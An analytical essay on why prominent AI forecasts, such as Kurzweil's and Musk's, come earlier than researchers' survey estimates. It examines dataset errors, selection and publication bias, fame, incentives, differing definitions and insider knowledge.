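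General ability is the hardest of the three to forecast, and success at forecasting the other two is a weak guide to it. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their beliefs about AI and other risks by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without materially changing each other's minds.

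Individual researchers' forecasts change a lot as new models come out. After GPT-5's release, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Some months later, the Redwood Research blog's post on large software projects reported that new models had repeatedly beaten its author's expectations. Both changes were reasonable responses to evidence, but they mean a researcher's forecast can depend on the month it was made.

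Alexander considered replacing all such forecasts with "we don't know" in very large letters. He decided against it because people use uncertainty selectively, concluding that if AI isn't definitely coming soon, it must be far away, or the reverse. The tournament's forecasters are a good example, since according to Hadshar, one of their arguments for expecting advanced AI later was that Kurzweil and others had been wrong before.

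## Why the best-known forecasts come earlier than researchers' estimates

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, and since 2024 Musk has usually put superhuman AI a year or two away. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have given dates between 2042 and 2061 for machines that can do every task, and much later dates for machines that can do every occupation. The best-known forecasts may be earlier because optimists talk more than other people, because famous people and companies gain from sounding confident, or because the people making them know something that others don't. In 2012, though, two researchers reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, so there may have been little difference to explain then.

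### The error that hid the gap

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. They then compared 62 predictions they believed came from experts with 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs. About 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others put AI 16 to 25 years away. A graph of 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same, and they concluded that experts added nothing.

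The public data did not record who was an expert. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person had reached a prediction. Sixty-two predictions carried the label "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. The other 33 included predictions by experts who had offered an argument.

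Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks appeared in both sets. Brad Darrach, the Life journalist who quoted Minsky, was among the "experts", while the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel was not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake. Their remaining result is that people who give reasons predict about the same dates as people who don't.

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that weren't about general AI, which left 65 entries. It then sorted the forecasters into four groups. For each person, it recorded the first year by which they seemed to be saying that human-level AI was more likely than not. The medians below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the group sizes from its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned the collection.

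| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median year | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

(The dataset page gives 2030 for futurists. Armstrong calculated the shares for Grace's post, and they fit groups of 15, 13, 22 and 8 people, so they probably include predictions from before 2000.)

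Futurists' dates were therefore about 20 years earlier than those of most AI researchers, but almost the same as those of AGI researchers. But the data include only six futurists, so one more could move the median by years. People made these predictions over at least 12 years, so two people who named the same year may have expected very different waits. The recorded year can also be later than the one a person had in mind. For example, someone who expects AI by 2020 is recorded as predicting 2060 if they are asked only whether it will exist by 2060 and say yes.

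Before 2000, futurists generally predicted later dates for AI than AI researchers did. The median date was 2031 for eight futurists and 1988 for seven researchers. This is partly because most of the researchers made their predictions much earlier, and people in every period have tended to predict that AI was a similar number of years away.

### When everyone answers the same question

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide a much better comparison in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

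All respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents then estimated the probability that experts would judge each scenario the closest match.

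| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The study pools the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts", who also considered the rapid scenario the least likely. Their individual forecasts varied far more than the group averages in the table. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less and another quarter gave it 60% or more, while the group averages differ by about six percentage points.

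The groups' economic forecasts were close too. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by about 2.5% a year until 2030. But when respondents had to assume rapid progress, the AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while the economists expected 3.5%.

Karger and colleagues contrast experts' forecasts with statements by company leaders. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, and Altman expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear. Even under rapid AI progress, the experts surveyed expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with only about half of the fall due to AI. Unemployment and labour force participation are different measures, but the experts and company leaders seem to have different views of the next few years.

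There are two reasons to be careful with the result. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted, or 3%, finished the survey, and its length of about eight hours may have discouraged engineers who expect superhuman AI next year. The rapid scenario also requires capable robots, so someone who agrees with Musk about "anything digital" could reasonably give it a low probability.

### Optimists go into the field

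People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this would make experts' forecasts too early even if they reasoned as well as anyone else. Suppose 100 equally well-informed people forecast AGI in 2050 on average, and that this average is right. The ten most optimistic, whose average is 2032, become AGI researchers. Their average is 18 years too early, while the other 90 average 2052, which is only two years too late.

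The four groups' dates come in the order this explanation predicts, but they would also do so if people working on AGI had learned that it was closer than outsiders thought. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't rule this out, so it treats the gaps between groups as a rough upper limit on the bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else.

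Other comparisons of experts with outsiders are inconclusive. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments, from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. The experts generally thought the developments were more likely, and they saw less risk and more benefit in AI. Either optimism or knowledge could explain these differences. By contrast, AI Impacts mentions a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which computer scientists and other academics held fairly similar views.

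Selection bias distorts results most when people pool predictions without checking who made them. Of the 41 public predictions since 2000 in the cleaned data, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, so the median of the whole list mostly reflects the views of people who staked their careers on the subject.

### Early dates are more likely to reach the public

A person who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to write a book about it, and a publisher has little reason to buy one. People also like to say things they think others don't believe. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that this habit should favour very late dates as well as very early ones, but only the early ones give readers something to worry about soon.

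This problem should affect surveys less. Respondents usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and most surveys are anonymous, so respondents can't become known for a surprising answer. If early dates are more likely to be published, surveys should give later dates than public statements by similar people. In three of the seven comparisons AI Impacts made, the survey's date fell within the range of comparable statements. The table shows the other four.

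| Survey | Median in the survey | Median in comparable statements | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews with AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews with AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
| AGI-09, a conference on AGI | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| Bainbridge, mostly people outside AI | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |

AI Impacts gives different figures for how much later the survey forecasts are: on the order of a decade on its dataset page, up to two decades elsewhere, and less than a decade on its page about publication biases.

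The data barely support any of these comparisons. Kruel's interviews count as both surveys and statements, so the first two partly compare the same answers with themselves. The 23-year difference depends on a median of 2062 for people outside AI, but the same page gives a median of 2101 for their statements since 2000. With that figure, the survey would be 16 years earlier than the statements. Publication bias very probably exists, but the estimate of a decade is more a guess than a measurement.

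All four group medians come from public statements, so this effect could fully explain the differences between them only if it were much stronger for futurists than for researchers. That is plausible, since futurists sell books and talks about the future while researchers can publish papers without mentioning a date, but nobody has tested it with these data.

### "Not by then" goes unrecorded

Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. The original dataset included only Kurzweil's prediction. Kapor had given no date for AI, so there was no obvious year to enter for him.

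AI Impacts describes a subtler form of the same problem. Imagine that ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe it, but the other five will write about something else, so nobody will learn their dates. If each writer expects AI in the middle of a decade, the median of the five published dates is 2025, while the median of all ten is 2050. None of the writers has exaggerated, but someone who honestly collected the predictions in their books would still place the group's median 25 years too early.

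The error can also go in other directions. One group in the original data was apparently asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction of 70 years and dropped the other answers, so the recorded date came almost entirely from the wording of the question.

Journalists face the same difficulty when they want a sceptic's view. Brooks's "no earlier than" dates are hard to put beside "2029" in a headline, and "I don't know, but not soon" is even harder. AI Impacts has tried to correct its data by recording both kinds of statement, but it can't account for opinions that people never expressed.

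### Dates within a lifetime

Another popular explanation is that forecasters want to live to see what they predict. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds, and compared them with the years the forecasters would turn 70. According to Rodney Brooks, the years matched for every forecaster.

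Maes didn't keep her data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly (2007) gathered predictions of the singularity to see whether the pattern held, and named the pattern after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. About half of the forecasters expected the singularity within their lifetimes, if we assume they live to 100. That assumption makes the test very easy to pass, since a 40-year-old would pass it with any date in the next 60 years. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, passes it with 2045, when he would be 97.

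Armstrong and Sotala ran a stricter test on 55 predictions of human-level AI. If forecasters choose dates near the end of their lives, the predicted year should usually be close to the year they can expect to die. Only 12 predictions, or 22%, were within five years of that year, about the share expected if the differences were spread evenly over 50 years.

If the claim were true, older people should predict shorter waits, because they have fewer years left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted wait, which means that age accounts for almost none of the variation in the answers (about 0.03%).

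The claim may still hold for uploading. People afraid of dying have more reason to hope for an early date for uploading than for a machine that can do office work, because only uploading might save their lives directly. AI Impacts makes this distinction, and it seems right, but the only evidence is Maes's lost chart.

Another, broader problem with the idea that early dates are wishful thinking is that some of the people who give the earliest dates are very frightened of what they predict. Kokotajlo's AI 2027 scenario, for example, is not a promise of eternal life. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner, which would be a much better test than comparing forecasters' ages.

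A related theory is that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away. A date that far off makes a forecaster's work seem relevant now, but nobody can show it was wrong until late in the forecaster's career. After Grace found the error, Armstrong still thought that every group except "others" favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* calls the evidence for such a tendency weak and finds little sign that it comes from bias. Kurzweil is a clear exception, since his predicted date of 2029 was 30 years away when he first gave it and is now three years away.

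### Fame and confidence

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent two decades tracking the political and economic forecasts of 284 experts. According to a summary from Marquette University Law School, their roughly 82,000 predictions were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and the famous experts did worse than the unknown ones.

In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock contrasts a hopeful view, that news outlets weed out experts with poor records as experts compete for their attention, with a sceptical view, that outlets choose people who tell the audience what it wants to hear. He thinks his results favour the sceptics. He told Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that an expert who wants a lot of media attention shouldn't be diffident. In *Ditch the 'Experts'*,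 Colvin (2006) pointed out to his own readers that the audience shares the blame, quoting Tetlock's description of experts, the media and the public as a "symbiotic triangle" in which each gets something from the others.

Bold forecasters also make some of the best individual predictions. Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who use many smaller ones. In WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, he says that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but that foxes predict better on average.

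A forecaster can have a poor overall record and still point to impressive successes. Suppose two forecasters consider 20 surprising events, each with a 10% chance of happening, and two of them happen. The hedgehog gave every event 90% and the fox gave every event 10%. The hedgehog's Brier score is 0.73, much worse than the fox's 0.09, but she can say that she foresaw two things almost nobody else expected. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu found that, among the futurists he graded, those with poor records often picked out a few hits, or statements that sounded vaguely like hits, and used them to sell their next predictions.

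Tetlock's results fit Kurzweil quite well, since Kurzweil relies on one big idea and is far more confident than his record justifies. But they better explain why famous forecasters are confident than why their dates are early. A person can also become famous by saying very confidently that machines will never think, as Dreyfus did. Tetlock studied forecasts about politics and economics, and no comparable study has followed hundreds of AI forecasters for twenty years.

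Fame from another field may have a different effect, as it doesn't always come with an early forecast. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traces how well-known scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs came to present AI as a threat to human existence between 2014 and 2018, and calls their knowledge of the subject questionable. But Hawking, the most famous scientist to issue such warnings, set a cautious limit of 100 years.

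### The view from the middle distance

MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied how engineers made nuclear missiles accurate, argues in *The Certainty Trough* that the people with the fewest doubts about a technology are those who depend on it or promote it without producing the knowledge themselves. They fall between two less certain groups. The people who do the research are fairly uncertain because they know how many judgement calls went into a result, and people who have distrusted the technology from the start are uncertain too.

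Researchers regularly see their systems fail, while futurists and chief executives mostly see published graphs and finished demonstrations. This difference could explain much of why futurists' and executives' forecasts come earlier than researchers' estimates.

The group medians only partly support this idea. Ordinary AI researchers give later dates than futurists, and people far from the field give the latest dates. But AGI researchers, who work on the problem most directly, give dates almost as early as the futurists do. Someone can also predict an early date while being very unsure of it, for example by giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

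Testing MacKenzie's idea properly would require asking people at three or more distances from the research how sure they are. Brauner and colleagues compared only two groups, which can't show a dip in the middle. Karger and colleagues had enough groups, but in most of their results they combined company employees with policy researchers, whom MacKenzie would want to keep separate.

### Money and recruitment

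For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mainly between 2017 and 2019. Many said they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to convince investors and secure funds. They also worried that hype would harm their research by leading people to expect, or fear, more than the research could deliver.

This is useful evidence because the specialists were describing their own behaviour and had little to gain from admitting it. But they described modest exaggeration to win funding, which is very different from predicting superintelligence by a particular year. If academics feel this pressure, company leaders who need tens of billions of dollars for data centres presumably feel more of it. Saying that AGI is close may also help them hire engineers who want to help build it. How much these incentives change the dates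 that leaders give is unknown.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed AI coverage in three leading American newspapers and found that most articles were cautious. Articles were more positive when only the developers or sellers of an AI tool were discussing it. People who build a tool may have good reasons to like it, so a positive tone doesn't prove that they were exaggerating.

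Statements that go against a speaker's interests, such as Zuckerberg's admission about agents, are a better guide. Amodei's warning about unemployment is harder to classify. He risks frightening customers and attracting regulators, but he also tells investors that the product is powerful enough to replace workers.

Incentives can also push predicted dates later. A company that promises AGI next year will have to explain itself if it fails to deliver, and academics who have spent their careers on one method may be reluctant to accept that a rival method is about to succeed. On balance, financial pressure probably favors early dates, at least for company leaders, but the evidence is mostly circumstantial.

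### Different questions

Some of the disagreement comes from people interpreting the terms differently. When Alexander Kruel asked researchers about machines "roughly as good as humans", Pei Wang took this to mean machines that process information by roughly the same principles as people, regardless of what they could do. Nils Nilsson changed the question to when machines could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. AI Impacts notes that at least one of them would have been misunderstood in a shorter survey. The specialists Galanos interviewed acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is.

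The way a milestone is defined can change its predicted date by more than any of the biases discussed so far. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date by 69 years, more than three times the gap between futurists and most AI researchers. Kurzweil's date is for passing the Turing test, not for HLMI.

People also mean different things by a forecast date. Some mean the year by which the predicted AI is more likely than not to exist, while others mean the earliest year that seems realistic. In 2023, the researchers as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Two people who both held that view could therefore give dates 20 years apart, and the one who said "we might have it by 2027" would get the news coverage.

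This explanation works well for Kurzweil but poorly for Musk. In September 2026 Musk predicted that AI could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. That is close to the researchers' definition of HLMI, although it leaves out cost, yet his date is at least 14 years earlier than theirs. Some of the difference is because he said only that AI "could" do this, but his record of predicting superhuman AI within a year or two, and then moving the date, suggests that this isn't the only reason.

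The Chicago survey is the best evidence of how much definitions matter. When economists, superforecasters and the public read the same three scenarios, their average answers were close together. The survey didn't include futurists or company leaders, so we don't know whether their dates would also have moved closer to the others'.

### Do insiders know more?

The people who gave early dates may have been better informed. If so, other researchers' estimates should move towards theirs as evidence comes in, as they have in recent surveys. The estimated date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the one Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, and 2042 in the survey of December 2024.

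In 2016 the researchers' date was 32 years later than Kurzweil's 2029. By the end of 2024 it had moved to 2042, 13 years later than his. If 2042 turns out to be right, 19 of the original 32 years came from researchers expecting HLMI too late, and only 13 from Kurzweil expecting it too early. The answers about occupations support him less, because that gap fell by only about a third, from 107 years to 69.

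The results of short-range forecasts also give some support to the insiders. Researchers underestimated how soon machines would master many language and coding tasks. On the AI questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists were more accurate than superforecasters, though both groups greatly underestimated progress.

This doesn't show that Kurzweil had better information. He published his date in 1999, using a hardware forecast that proved far too optimistic, and he had no access to the systems that later changed researchers' minds. Early AI researchers were insiders too, and most of the dates they gave before 2000 have passed. The surveys may partly reflect a change of mood after ChatGPT, since researchers' dates for individual tasks hardly moved between 2022 and 2023.

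Company leaders see new models before the public does and know how much computing power their companies are about to buy. This private information should help most with forecasts about their own laboratories over the next year or so. Amodei's prediction about code fits this, because it was roughly right about Anthropic and wrong about most other companies.

Access to classified material made virtually no difference to the accuracy of Tetlock's political experts, according to the account from Marquette University Law School. AI leaders are somewhat better placed to forecast than an analyst with classified information, because they decide what their companies build. But they can't control whether it will work, and they get almost no feedback on questions about AGI to teach them how far to trust their own judgment.

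If the leaders' early dates came mainly from private information, the people who build the models should give similar dates, since they see the same results, often first. Karger and colleagues recruited research and engineering staff from companies that develop or apply leading models. When these staff were grouped with policy researchers, the middle half of the group put the probability of rapid progress by 2030 between 5% and 20%. The sample is too small and too mixed to rule out a large difference between company staff and policy researchers. Still, it suggests that most people close to the technology are much less sure than the leaders who speak for it.
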